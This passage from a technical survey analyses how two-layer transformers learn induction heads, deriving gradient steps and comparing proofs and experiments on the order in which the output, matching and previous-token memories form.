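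$$\nabla_{W_K^2} L = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat p(k) - \mathbb{1}\{y = k\}\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_k(t)\; h_T\, (h_t - \bar h)^\top \Big].$$

The query $h_T$ is on the left and the key is on the right. The average $\bar h$ appears because, under a softmax, attention to one position can rise only if it falls elsewhere. Every term has $s_k(t)$ as a factor, so the gradient would be zero if the output memory were still empty.

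After the first step, $s_k(t)$ is about $\alpha = \eta/(NT)$ if position $t$ holds token $k$ and close to zero otherwise. Substituting this and $\hat p(k) = 1/N$ leaves, at each position, the factor $\alpha\,(\mathbb{1}\{z_t = y\} - 1/N)$. The constant $1/N$ drops out because the differences $h_t - \bar h$ sum to zero. One step of size $\eta$ therefore gives

$$W_K^2 = \frac{\eta\, \alpha}{T}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, h_T \sum_{t:\, z_t = y} (h_t - \bar h)^\top \Big].$$

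The step pairs the query at the final trigger with the difference between what the answer positions contain and what an average position contains. Bietti and colleagues simplify the architecture here so that queries and values contain only token and positional embeddings, and keys contain only the first-layer averages.

The excess trace of the trigger at the output position $t_o$ is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{t_o} - \frac{1}{T}\Big(\sum_{t=t_o-1}^{T} \frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{T}\Big).$$

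The first term is the trace at $t_o$, and the second is the average trace over the sequence, including the extra copy of the trigger at position $T$. For $T = 256$:

| Output position | Trace of the trigger there | Average trace | Signal $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.0112 | 0.051 |
| 64 | 0.0156 | 0.0055 | 0.010 |
| 128 | 0.0078 | 0.0028 | 0.0050 |
| 240 | 0.0042 | 0.0003 | 0.0039 |

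At position 128, the middle of the sequence, the signal is $1.3/T$. The signal is positive wherever the output appears, since $\gamma T$ is roughly $T/t_o - \log(T/t_o)$ and a positive number exceeds its logarithm. Bietti and colleagues expect $t_o$ to be near the middle. If the first trigger is equally likely at every position, the average signal is 0.016, about three times the value at position 128, because the signal is much larger when the output appears early.

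The matching pair for one trigger then has the score

$$w_E(q)^\top W_K^2\, \Phi_1 w_E(q) \approx \frac{\eta\, \alpha}{NT}\, \gamma,$$

with another factor $1/N$ because only one sequence in $N$ has this trigger.

Restricting the values to token embeddings also removes the spurious pairs of the first step, which link the trace of a token to the prediction of that token. These pairs would probably do little harm here, because the trace of the output is present at every position from $t_o$ onwards, along with the trace of the trigger. For an output at position 128, with $\tau \approx 0.7$, the spurious pairs would add about 0.0014 to the signal of 0.0050.

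The averaging over earlier tokens also appears outside the bigram task. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derived the early weights of attention-only transformers trained on natural text, with all weights trained together. They criticise Bietti and colleagues for freezing some weights and training the others one at a time, but their own formula for the key-query matrices contains the same average, in which each token in a prefix of length $k$ has weight $1/k$. At this stage every layer has the same formula, so the separate roles of attending to the previous token and matching tokens must arise later in training. In Theorem 3, the simplified architecture assigns these roles in advance.

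### The error bound fails at the size of the experiments

The theorem also has to show that wrong pairs stay weaker than the matching pair. A wrong pair links the trigger "a" to the trace of some other token. Bietti and colleagues bound these scores, and their result is

$$w_E(j)^\top W_K^2\, \Phi_1 w_E(i) \approx \frac{\eta\, \alpha}{NT}\Big\{ \Omega\Big(\frac{1}{T}\Big)\, \mathbb{1}\{i = j\} + O\Big(\frac{T}{N}\Big) \Big\}.$$

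The notation $\Omega(1/T)$ means at least a constant times $1/T$, and $O(T/N)$ means at most a constant times $T/N$. The signal is certain to exceed the error only if $1/T$ is much larger than $T/N$, so $N$ must be much larger than $T^2$. In the experiments, $T^2$ is 65,536 and $N$ is 65. The bound therefore allows an error of order 3.9, about a thousand times the signal, which is of order 0.004. Even a vocabulary of 50,000 subword tokens would be too small for sequences of this length.

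The $T/N$ comes from accidental copies of the answer. With 65 characters and 256 positions, any "b" occurs about four times besides its required appearance after the trigger, and each copy adds its own surroundings to the update. Bietti and colleagues add up the largest possible size of each contribution. They call this a "crude bound" and note that a finer one could use the fact that the accidental copies have nearly the same distribution whatever the answer is.

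At every position, the first-layer average spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens seen so far. If the positions that hold the answer have more of the trigger's trace than average, they must therefore have less of the other tokens' traces, by the same total amount. In a single sequence, this deficit is uneven. For instance, the "b" at position 128 has an excess trace of "b" itself, so training on one sequence would also store the wrong pair of "a" with the trace of "b". Averaged over all sequences with trigger "a", however, the other 64 characters are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share of the deficit. With an excess of 0.0050 for "a", each wrong character gets about $-0.00008$.

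By the formula above, accidental copies of the answer reduce the signal at position 128 only slightly, from 0.0050 to about 0.0048. With unlimited data and orthogonal embeddings, the step therefore ranks every matching pair first even at $N = 65$ and $T = 256$. The requirement that $N$ be far above $T^2$ comes from the method of proof.

This fits the experiments, in which the matching memory forms at exactly these sizes and the model copies with near-perfect accuracy. The experiments do not test the single step, since they use many small steps, limited batches and 128-dimensional embeddings. Kawata and colleagues give a finite-sample guarantee for a similar step in their one-layer model. For one sequence length and a fixed number of triggers, the number of sequences required grows as $N^3$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $N^5 T^2$ for the output step. At $N = 65$, this is still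 about 275,000 sequences before logarithmic factors and constants.

### When position predicts where the answer is

The query at the final trigger contains $p_T$ as well as $w_E(q)$, and the first-layer averages contain positional embeddings as well as tokens, so the step can store pairs of positions. These pairs nearly vanish if the output is equally likely at every position, because the positions that hold the answer are then on average no different from the rest. Bietti and colleagues mention a leftover mixture of positional embeddings, which is larger if outputs cluster in one part of the sequence.

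Kawata and colleagues studied the case where position does predict the answer. In their training data, $\ell$ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and another $\ell$ come between its output and the second trigger. The output is at position $\ell + 2$ and the second trigger is at $T = 2\ell + 3$, so the output is always at $(T+1)/2$. A model can find the output by matching the trigger or by computing this position. Both methods are perfectly accurate on the training data, but only matching works when the two gaps differ.

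One step on the key-query matrix stores both kinds of pair. With a single length and a single trigger, the step links the query vectors $p_T$ and $w_E(q)$ equally strongly to the position of the output and to the slot that holds the preceding token. With more lengths and triggers, only sequences that contain a given trigger strengthen the matching pair for that trigger, whatever their length, and only sequences of a given length strengthen the position pair for that length, whatever their trigger.

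If $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with gap $\ell$, the contribution of that gap is roughly proportional to $q_\ell/\ell$, since uniform attention gives each position in a longer sequence less weight. Kawata and colleagues therefore measure diversity by

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

They prove that if $R$ is below a threshold proportional to one over the number of triggers, the trained model copies correctly for any pair of gaps. If $R is above a second threshold of the same order, the model fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. If all gaps from 10 to 19 are equally common, $R$ is 0.14, and extending the range to 109 lowers it to 0.04. With more triggers, the threshold is lower, so the training data need a wider range of gaps. One could not tell from the training accuracy which method a model had learned.

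In the bigram task, the first trigger can be almost anywhere, and its position is a weak predictor of where the second will be, so a positional shortcut is much less useful.

### The previous-token memory needs both of the others

With $W_K^2$ in place but $W_K^1$ still zero, the second-layer head can respond to traces of the trigger, but every position from the first trigger onwards contains one. Suppose the trigger appears first at position 127 and again at position 256. The trace is strongest at position 127, where it is 1/127. It is 1/128 both at position 128, which holds the output, and at position 256, whose average includes the trigger twice. Two of the three strongest traces are at copies of the trigger, and Bietti and colleagues expect the model to predict the trigger itself. Multiplying $W_K^2$ by a larger constant would not help, because the head would eventually attend to position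 127. The first layer has to concentrate the trace at position 128.

Bietti and colleagues again treat the predictions as $1/N$ and make several further simplifications:

- The first layer uses only positional embeddings in its queries and keys, and only token embeddings in its values.
- The second layer uses only token embeddings in its query and values.
- The output and matching memories contain only the intended pairs, with weights $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$.
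- A linear function replaces the second-layer softmax.

If $u_t$ is the second-layer score of position $t$ and $\bar u$ is the average score, the linear version gives position $t$ the attention

$$\beta_t = \frac{1}{T}\big(1 + u_t - \bar u\big).$$

This approximation is accurate when the scores are small. They are small in most sequences because the traces are weak before the first layer is trained. Even with $\alpha' = 10$, a trace of 1/128 gives a score of only 0.08. The approximation is poor if the trigger appears in the first few positions, where its trace is strong.

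We can now follow how a change in $W_K^1$ reaches the prediction. Let $a_{ts}$ be the attention that position $t$ pays to position $s$ in the first layer. The trace of the trigger at the output position has strength $a_{t_o, t_q}$, where $t_q = t_o - 1$ is the position of the first trigger. The matching memory turns this trace into the score $u_{t_o} = \alpha'\, a_{t_o, t_q}$, and the linear softmax turns the score into extra attention of about $\alpha'\, a_{t_o,t_q}/T$. The output memory then adds $\alpha$ times this attention to the score of the correct token. Altogether, the correct score gains

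$$\frac{\alpha\, \alpha'}{T}\; a_{t_o,\, t_o - 1}.$$

If either $\alpha$ or $\alpha'$ is zero, looking back at the trigger doesn't affect the prediction, and the gradient with respect to $W_K^1$ is zero. The previous-token memory therefore cannot start forming before the other two in this simplified model.

The last ingredient is the derivative of the first-layer softmax. At $W_K^1 = 0$, position $t$ divides its attention equally among $t$ positions, and

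$$\frac{\partial a_{ts}}{\partial W_K^1} = \frac{1}{t}\; p_t\, \big(p_s - \bar p_{1:t}\big)^\top,$$

where $\bar p_{1:t}$ is the average of the first $t$ positional embeddings. Averaging over sequences brings in the probability that the first trigger is at position $t - 1$. For large $T$ and $N$, one gradient step gives

$$p_t^\top W_K^1\, p_s \approx \frac{\eta\, \alpha\, \alpha'}{T\, t}\; \mathbb{P}(t_q = t-1)\, \Big(\mathbb{1}\{s = t-1\} - \frac{1}{t}\Big), \qquad s \le t.$$

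For every query position $t$, the previous position gets the highest score and all other positions get the same slightly negative one.

The derivation leaves out terms of order $1/N$, which again look too large to ignore in the experiments, because $1/N$ is 0.015 while $\mathbb{P}(t_q = t-1)$ is only $1/255$, or 0.004, for a uniformly placed trigger. These terms also come from accidental copies of the answer. The proof subtracts their average over all answers from their average for one particular answer. These averages are almost equal, so most of the error cancels.

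Because each gradient contains the weights of the memories above it, the three steps differ enormously in strength. With $T = 256$, $N = 65$, an output at position 128 for the second step, and a step size of 16,640 throughout, the output pairs reach a weight of 1, the matching pairs reach 0.005, and the previous-token pair for position 64 gains a lead of 0.00002 over the other positions. A theorem with one step per matrix therefore has to use much larger steps for the attention memories. These numbers indicate that the first updates to $W_K^1$ are by far the weakest, but they do not predict how long each memory takes to form in ordinary training, where the steps are small and numerous and the matrices grow together.

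### Late positions receive the least signal

The previous position's lead over the others is proportional to $\mathbb{P}(t_q = t-1)/t$. The probability that the first trigger is at position $t - 1$ matters because only sequences with the trigger there train this pair. The factor $1/t$ comes from the softmax, in which a small change in one score moves less attention when more positions share it.

If the first trigger is equally likely at every position, the lead falls as $1/t$. The lead at position 64 is a quarter of the lead at position 16, and at position 256 it is a sixteenth. In text with common triggers, a first appearance is also less likely at later positions, so the lead falls faster than $1/t$.

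Bietti and colleagues observed such a decline in training. They trained the simplified model without its feed-forward layer, with five random triggers per sequence and the loss restricted to repeated outputs. The recall score of $W_K^1$ rose much faster for positions before 64 than for late positions. They attribute this, like the weak late entries in the trained matrix, to most triggers first appearing early.

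Their explanation covers the probability in the formula but not the factor $1/t$, and the experiment does not separate the two. Unlike the theorem, the experiment also counts third and later appearances of a trigger. At a third appearance, the position after the second appearance also holds the answer, so late pairs can receive some signal that the theorem omits. This extra signal probably fades once the model has learned the early pairs, because it then predicts the output correctly and little error remains.

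The formula assumes exactly orthogonal embeddings, in which case the correct pair ranks first at every position, however small its lead. Recall depends only on this ranking, so the formula alone does not explain a low recall score. Real embeddings overlap, so the strong early pairs add noise to the weak late ones. In 256 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/16. In units where the lead at position $t$ is $1/t$, the pair for position 2 alone adds noise of about 0.02 to scores that involve later positions, which is larger than the correct score beyond position 50. A larger step size would not help, because it would raise the signal and the noise equally. Further training can cancel the noise, but only through the small gradients that late positions receive.

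### Absolute and relative positions

Wang and Sato traced the weakness at late positions to how the model represents position. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector $p_t$, so the first layer must learn "127 follows 126" and "128 follows 127" as separate pairs. Their relative encoding uses the same vector $r_{-1}$ for "one step back" at every position, and the first layer pairs that vector with the current token.

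They took the same three gradient steps with this encoding. The first two have the same result as before, and the third stores pairs between tokens and $r_{-1}$. To leading order, their derivation gives for every token $v$

$$w_E(v)^\top W_K^1\, r_{-1} \approx \frac{\eta\, \alpha\, \alpha'}{NT} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{\mathbb{P}(t_q = t-1)}{t}.$$

The factor $1/N$ is missing from the published formula but follows from the derivation, because the token at the position that must look back is the output, and $v$ is the output in only one of every $N$ sequences.

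The score does not depend on the position of $v$. Sequences whose first trigger is at position 5 or position 200 both strengthen pairs with $r_{-1}$, and their contributions add up. Sequences with early triggers still contribute most, but the pairs they strengthen also apply at late positions. For $T = 256$, $N = 65$ and a uniformly placed trigger, the relative pair is as strong as the absolute pair for position 13. It is weaker than the absolute pairs for earlier positions and about 20 times stronger than the one for position 256.

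The softmax magnifies the difference. Suppose that both encodings give the previous token a lead of 8 at position 64. The absolute lead then falls as $1/t$, while the relative lead stays constant. The attention to the previous token would be:

| Position | Absolute: lead | Absolute: attention | Relative: lead | Relative: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | nearly 100% | 8 | 99% |
| 64 | 8 | 98% | 8 | 98% |
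| 128 | 4 | 30% | 8 | 96% |
| 256 | 2 | 3% | 8 | 92% |

In this calculation, the absolute encoding works well up to about position 64 and has almost stopped working at 256.

To compare the two encodings, Wang and Sato trained 256-dimensional models without a feed-forward layer on sequences of 256 characters with five random triggers. After 1,000 iterations, the model with relative positions had stored over 90% of its intended pairs in $W_K^1$, while the model with absolute positions had failed to store most of the pairs for positions beyond 128. The test is easier for the relative memory, which needs only 65 pairs, one for each character, while the absolute memory needs 255. But this is also part of the advantage of relative positions, since there is less to store and each pair appears in more of the data.

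In a second experiment, the model was trained on sequences of 128 characters and tested on sequences of 256. The memory score measures how well the first layer has learned to attend to the previous token.

| Encoding | Accuracy, positions below 128 | Accuracy, positions below 256 | Memory score, below 128 | Memory score, below 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
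| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The absolute model could not have done well beyond position 128, since training had never used those positional embeddings. Its attention maps show that the first layer stops attending to the previous token after about position 100, so the weakness begins within the range used in training.

The model's accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points, although the memory score fell by almost two thirds. Wang and Sato point out that the accuracy below position 256 includes all the early positions. The model also often succeeds at late positions. If a trigger first appears at position 20, the trace at position 21 is enough to copy its output at position 250. The model fails when a trigger first appears late in the sequence. If we treat positions as independent, a character that makes up 5% of the text is absent from the first 128 positions in only about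 0.1% of sequences. A character that makes up 0.5% is absent in 53% of them, but such characters are seldom triggers.

With relative positions, the first layer of the trained model sometimes attended to the current token instead of the previous one. Wang and Sato attribute this to the gradient step, which can also store pairs between tokens and $r_0$, the vector for zero steps back.

The other weakness is that the first layer has no stored pair for a token from outside the training distribution, so it does not attend to the previous token and the induction head does not activate. With absolute positions, the first layer can still attend to the previous token because its query is a position, not a token. Wang and Sato regard this as the one case in which only the absolute encoding works.

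This advantage is smaller for the complete circuit, because the previous-token memory learns its pair for $v$ from sequences in which $v$ is the output, and the output memory learns to predict $v$ from the same sequences. If $v$ never appeared as an output, an absolute encoding would let the head find $v$, but the output memory would have no pair for predicting it. Wang and Sato's construction of the relative memory sums over the possible triggers. With random triggers this includes every character, but with fixed triggers the sum would have to run over the possible outputs, because they occupy the positions that attend to the previous token.

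*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves a related result for relative positions, that gradient descent on a reduced two-layer transformer learns an induction head on sequences from a first-order Markov chain. The proof covers training of the positional encodings and attention weights and assumes the other parts are already close to optimal.

Wang and Sato also construct a three-layer transformer that copies without positional vectors. Its first layer computes each token's position using a special start token. The second layer gives every position a score proportional to its place in the sequence and excludes the current position, so the previous position always scores highest. The third layer then matches and copies as before. Wang and Sato show that suitable weights exist but did not analyse whether gradient descent would find them.

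## Tests of the learning order

Theorem 3 fills the output memory first, the matching memory second and the previous-token memory last. Bietti and colleagues chose that order for the proof, so the theorem shows that the sequence works but not that ordinary training follows it. A test could show that one memory cannot form before another, because its gradient carries no useful signal until the other has formed, or only that one forms more easily when both are missing. Strong evidence supports the claim that the output memory has to come first. For the two attention memories, the evidence mainly shows that the matching memory starts to form more easily than the previous-token memory.

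### Freezing part of the model

Bietti and colleagues tested the learning order in the same setup in which $W_K^1$ learned early positions first. That setup had no feed-forward matrix, five random triggers and a loss only on repeated outputs. They froze some of the three remaining matrices at their random starting values for 300 iterations, then trained all three. At 512 sequences per iteration, the freeze lasted 153,600 sequences, or about 39 million characters.

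The key-query matrices learned nothing while $W_O^2$ was frozen. When both key-query matrices were frozen instead, $W_O^2$ still learned its pairs, although accuracy stayed poor. Bietti and colleagues conclude that the model both can and must learn $W_O^2$, the output memory, first.

In Theorem 3, the gradient of $W_K^2$ is zero because the output memory is zero. In the experiment, $W_O^2$ started at random values, so the gradient was not zero, but a rough calculation shows why it was useless. At $d = 128$, a random $W_O^2$ gives the prediction "b" a score of about ±0.09 when "b" is retrieved. Any of the 65 characters can follow a trigger, so the gradient for a matching pair averages 65 such scores, and the average is typically about 0.011 in size. A trained output memory with weight 1 would give an average of 1, so the random signal is about a hundred times weaker. Its sign is also random,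 so it is as likely to move attention away from the right position as towards it. A freeze of 300 iterations can't prove that the key-query matrices would never learn, but a longer freeze would not correct the sign.

Bietti and colleagues also found that the model learned $W_K^2$ with $W_K^1$ frozen more easily than it learned $W_K^1$ with $W_K^2$ frozen. The traces left by an untrained first layer are faint but positive for every token. An untrained $W_K^2$ gives the first layer nothing comparable, because its scores for matching a token to its trace have random signs and nearly cancel over the 65 characters. Some of the difference may also come from the recall scores, which require 255 correct pairs for $W_K^1$ and 65 for $W_K^2$.

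Training the matching and previous-token memories together worked better than training either alone, and Bietti and colleagues suggest a feedback loop as the reason. The signal in the second step of Theorem 3 indicates how strong this loop could be. For an output at position 128, an untrained first layer gives the matching memory a signal of 0.0050, while a finished first layer would give nearly 1, about 200 times as much. In the other direction, a stronger matching memory increases the gradient for $W_K^1$. The matching memory can therefore start forming alone, but it probably grows mostly alongside the previous-token memory.

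### Three numbers trained together

Muşat and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) proved a result about the learning order without training the parts one at a time. Each of their sequences lists $n$ items with their labels, then repeats one item, and the model has to output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors, new in every sequence, so the model cannot solve the task by memorising labels in its weights. Each item also has a random positional vector, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. The first layer can use this swap to match each label to its item.

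The model has two attention layers and a linear output layer. Each attention layer appends its result to the stream instead of adding it, which keeps the vectors separate. With vectors of dimension $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 at $D = 32$. If all weights start at zero and training uses the population gradient, the 19 numbers that Muşat and colleagues tracked completely describe the weights throughout training, for any $D$.

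The proof uses symmetry. Rotating or reflecting all items and labels by the same matrix $E$ leaves the data distribution unchanged, and therefore the average gradient too. For a block $G$ of the gradient that links token vectors to token vectors, this means $E G E^\top = G$ for every such $E$, and only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy that. A block that links token vectors to positional vectors must be zero, because flipping the sign of all the token vectors would flip the sign of the block. Blocks between positional vectors can contain multiples of the identity and the swap. The argument works whenever the weights already have this form, as zero weights do, and every gradient step preserves the form.

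We can call the three numbers that make up the copying circuit $w_{\text{out}}$, $w_{\text{match}}$ and $w_{\text{prev}}$, after the memories they correspond to. To calculate how long each takes to grow, Muşat and colleagues add several assumptions:

- Only these three numbers can change, and all of them start at zero.
- Training is gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, on a squared loss.
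- All input vectors have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal.
- The query always repeats the last item in the list.
- No position attends to itself.

Let $A$ be the share of second-layer attention on the right label. The other $2n - 1$ positions divide the rest equally, and the loss becomes

$$L = (1 - w_{\text{out}} A)^2 + w_{\text{out}}^2\, \frac{(1-A)^2}{2n-1},$$

$$A = \frac{s}{s + 2n - 1}, \qquad s = \exp\!\left( w_{\text{match}}\, \frac{e^{w_{\text{prev}}}}{e^{w_{\text{prev}}} + 2n - 2} \right).$$

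The fraction in the exponent is the trace of the item at its label's position, which is $1/(2n-1)$ before training.

While attention is uniform, the right label makes up $1/(2n)$ of what the second layer retrieves. The squared loss contributes a factor of 2, so $w_{\text{out}}$ grows at the rate $(1 - w_{\text{out}})/n$ and approaches 1 over a time of order $n$.

Two small factors slow the growth of $w_{\text{match}}$. The trace it depends on is about $1/(2n)$, and raising one position's score raises that position's attention by only about $1/(2n)$ times as much. With $w_{\text{out}}$ near 1, $w_{\text{match}}$ grows at a rate of about $1/(2n^2)$, so learning it takes time of order $n^2$.

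The rate for $w_{\text{prev}}$ is nearly $w_{\text{match}}$ times the rate for $w_{\text{match}}$. It is zero until matching begins and stays below the rate for $w_{\text{match}}$ while $w_{\text{match}}$ is below 1. The time is again of order $n^2$.

Muşat and colleagues define a number as having emerged once it exceeds 1/2. They prove that $w_{\text{out}}$ emerges first, then $w_{\text{match}}$, then $w_{\text{prev}}$. For large $n$, their equations give emergence times of about $0.7n$, $n^2$ and $1.7n^2$, respectively. These are roughly 11, 260 and 450 units of time with 16 pairs, and 44, 4,000 and 7,100 with 64 pairs.

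The threshold of 1/2 matters for the last two. Dividing their growth rates and integrating gives an exact relation that holds throughout training:

$$w_{\text{prev}} + \frac{e^{w_{\text{prev}}} - 1}{2n-2} = \frac{w_{\text{match}}^2}{2}.$$

For $n = 16$, it gives these values:

| $w_{\text{match}}$ | $w_{\text{prev}}$ | Attention on the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 3.3% |
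| 2 | 1.83 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 3.47 | 13% |
| 4 | 4.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 5.37 | 72% |

Uniform attention would already give the right label 3.1%, so the circuit hardly works when all three numbers have emerged by this definition. The previous-token number then overtakes the matching number when both are about 2.3, so a threshold of 3 would reverse the order in which the two emerge. At that crossing, the right label gets only about 5% of the attention. The theorem establishes which attention memory starts first, but the other one can be stronger by the time the model copies.

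Muşat and colleagues simulated training with the same three numbers and found that the times to reach the threshold agree with the predicted growth. For the two attention numbers, they lowered the threshold to 0.1 so that the two times would differ more clearly. By the equations above, $w_{\text{prev}}$ takes about four times as long as $w_{\text{match}}$ to reach 0.1, but less than twice as long to reach 0.5. These simulations check the calculation under its own assumptions. The circuit also forms in much the same way when all the weights can change, which better supports the restriction to three numbers.

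Two of the assumptions affect the rates. The first is that a single $w_{\text{prev}}$ serves every position in the list, whereas the absolute positions used by Bietti and colleagues require a separate pair for each. In Theorem 3, with the other memories at fixed strength, the signal for a late previous-token pair is of order $1/T^3$, compared with $1/T^2$ for a matching pair. Absolute positions should therefore make the previous-token memory lag further behind. The second assumption is that the query always repeats the last item. This is the slowest case for matching, because an untrained first layer leaves its weakest traces at the end of the list. Targets at random positions would probably speed up matching.

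### Markov chains and the unigram stage

A different task removes both the triggers and the stored bigrams. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, generated each training sequence from a new Markov chain, usually with two or three states. The transition probabilities change with every sequence, so the model has to estimate them from the context. If $i$ has had a successor $c_i$ times so far, and that successor was $j$ in $c_{ij}$ cases, the best estimate with $k$ states and uniformly random transition probabilities is

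$$\hat p(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{c_i + k}.$$

In a two-state chain where "B" has followed "A" four times out of five, adding one to each transition count gives a probability of 5/7, or 0.71, that "B" will follow the next "A". An induction head that attends equally to all earlier successors of "A" would give 0.8. The two estimates converge as the context grows.

Two-layer transformers learned the task in stages. Their predictions were uniform at first, then moved close to the unigram strategy, which predicts each state by its frequency in the sequence and ignores the current state. After a long plateau, the loss dropped again and the predictions approached the bigram estimate above. The loss of one-layer transformers never dropped a second time. When each token depended on the two before it, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform, unigram, bigram and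 trigram predictions.

An output-first order would produce the unigram plateau, because an output memory that works while attention is still uniform can base predictions only on token counts. The evidence is indirect, since Edelman and colleagues inferred the stages from the model's predictions and did not score its output matrix. But it comes from transformers in which all the weights trained together.

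To study the two attention layers, they used a minimal model with no softmax and a fixed output that copies the attended token. Its score for state $j$ after position $p$ is

$$f_j(p) = \sum_{t \le p} \mathbb{1}\{x_t = j\} \sum_{m=1}^{t} v_m\, W[x_p,\, x_{t-m+1}].$$

The vector $v$ represents the first layer, where $v_1$ corresponds to the current token, $v_2$ to the previous one, and so on. The matrix $W$ does the matching. Setting $v_2 = 1$, the rest of $v$ to zero and $W$ to the identity gives bigram counts. Setting $v_1 = 1$, the rest of $v$ to zero and every entry of $W$ to 1 gives unigram counts.

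Edelman and colleagues started both parts at constant values and calculated two gradient steps for chains with two states. After the first step, the diagonal entries of $W$ have grown about four times as much as the others, so the matching layer is already moving towards the right solution. The growth of $v_m$ in a sequence of length $T$ is, to leading order, proportional to

$$\frac{(T-m+1)(T-m+2)}{2}.$$

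This expression counts the pairs of positions $t \le p$ for which the model can look back that far from $t$. At $T = 100$, it is 2% larger for the current token than for the previous one. A constant $W$ gives every lookup the same score, so the loss carries no information about which earlier token would be useful to retrieve. Once $W$ gives matches higher scores, the second step makes $v_2$ the largest entry.

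The matching layer therefore gets a correct signal one step before the previous-token layer. Because the output is fixed, the calculation cannot show whether the output memory comes first. Edelman and colleagues also saw signs of the same order in full transformers but describe that evidence as less clear. Attention maps can hardly establish the order, for the same reason that prefix-matching scores cannot.

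Edelman and colleagues also argue that the unigram solution delays copying. While $W$ is still close to constant, the gradient slightly favours $v_1$ over $v_2$, which moves the first layer towards the unigram solution. This continues for longer if $W$ changes slowly. To test for a delay, they trained transformers on several mixtures of chains, from those where unigram counts are the best possible predictor to those where they are useless, and evaluated all the models on the original task. Models trained without a useful unigram signal learned much faster and had no long plateau.

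That comparison may mix two effects. In a two-state chain, unigram counts are useless only if both states switch with the same probability. If this probability is uniform between 0 and 1, the squared correlation between neighbouring tokens averages 1/3. In the original task, where the two states have independent switching probabilities, it averages 1/6. Removing the unigram signal would therefore also double the average strength of the bigram signal. The calculated first step supports the idea that the unigram signal delays learning, since the strong preference for $v_1$ disappears on chains with equal switching probabilities, but the experiment does not show how much of the speed-up comes from removing that delay.

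They also prove that two gradient steps are enough to reach the bigram solution in the minimal model. The second step uses different data, consisting of the most informative chains. Like Theorem 3, this result therefore shows that a designed schedule works.

### Proofs that train the previous-token layer first

In two other proofs, training forms the previous-token layer before the matching layer. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, consider sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier position, its parent. The parents are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities change from one sequence to the next. If the parent is always the previous position, the task is the same as that of Edelman and colleagues, except that the final token is drawn at random.

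Their algorithm first trains a matrix $A^{(1)}$ of attention scores between positions, which starts at zero. It then trains a matrix $A^{(2)}$ of matching scores between tokens. The output is fixed and copies the attended token. $A^{(2)}$ starts at $\beta_0 I$, a small positive multiple of the identity, so a weak but correct matching memory is there from the beginning. With $S$ tokens and sequences of length $T$, the gradient for row $i$ of $A^{(1)}$ is approximately

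$$-\frac{\beta_0}{S\,T}\; J_i\, g_i,$$

where $J_i$ is the derivative of the softmax and $g_i$ measures how informative each earlier position is about position $i$.

If $\beta_0$ were zero, this gradient would vanish, as it does for $W_K^1$ in Theorem 3. If $\beta_0$ were negative, the first layer would learn not to attend to the parent. Any small positive value scales all the entries of $g_i$ equally, so it affects only the speed of learning. The parent has the largest entry because information about a token can only be lost along a chain of dependencies. In the second stage, $A^{(2)}$ grows until it is of order $\log T$.

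The same formula explains why the models of Edelman and colleagues temporarily learned to look back one, three or five tokens, but not two or four. For a two-state chain with correlation $\lambda$ between neighbours, the entry of $g_i$ for the token $m$ places back is the average of $\lambda^{m+1}$. If the switching probabilities are independent and uniform, this average is 1/6 for one place back, 0 for two and 1/15 for three. Looking three places back is no use in the final circuit, but it still gets 40% as much signal as looking one place back, which is the correct distance.

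Nichani and colleagues' main experiments used 10 tokens and sequences of length 20. They started both attention matrices and the output matrix at zero and trained them together, and the models still learned the same circuit. Neither attention matrix has any gradient while the output matrix is zero, so the output matrix must have changed first in these runs, a step the proof leaves out.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to tokens with several parents. Several first-layer heads copy earlier tokens, a feed-forward layer selects which copies to compare, and a second attention layer matches them with a strength set by a single number $a$. The values go straight to the output, so there is again no output memory to learn. In the proof, training updates the selector first, then the first-layer heads, then $a$.

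This result depends heavily on the starting conditions. The number $a$ has to be positive, although it can be very small, at most of order $L^{-3/2}$ for sequences of length $L$. Each head must also start by attending more to its own position in the window of earlier tokens than to the others. With three heads, each must start with at least 98.9% of its attention on that position, so the first layer is almost complete before training begins, although Chen and colleagues describe this condition as slightly breaking the symmetry between the heads.

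Chen and colleagues say that they separate the stages mainly for analytical convenience. They expect the same order when everything trains together, because the selector converges exponentially fast, the heads polynomially and $a$ only logarithmically, and they report similar convergence in joint training. Those rates describe how each part finishes training. If $a$ starts near zero and trains with the rest, it should move first, because the gradients for the selector and the heads contain the factor $a$ and its own gradient does not. Only the slow final growth of $a$ would come last.

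The analyses differ mainly in what they supply at the start:

| Analysis | Output | Matching | Previous token | Order of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues, Theorem 3 | zero | zero | zero | output, matching, previous token (chosen) |
| Muşat and colleagues | zero | zero | zero | all together; output starts first, then matching |
| Edelman and colleagues, minimal model | fixed and correct | constant | constant | both together; matching starts first |
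| Nichani and colleagues | fixed and correct | weak but correct | zero | previous token, matching (chosen) |
| Chen and colleagues | fixed and correct | weak and positive | almost complete | selector, previous token, matching strength (chosen) |

The two staged proofs do not test whether the output memory forms first, because neither involves learning an output memory. They do rule out a strict version of the claim that the previous-token memory forms last. The previous-token memory can form only if the matching memory has the right sign, but the matching memory can be very weak, so the first layer can finish training before the matching memory grows strong.

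## Why copying accuracy rises late and suddenly

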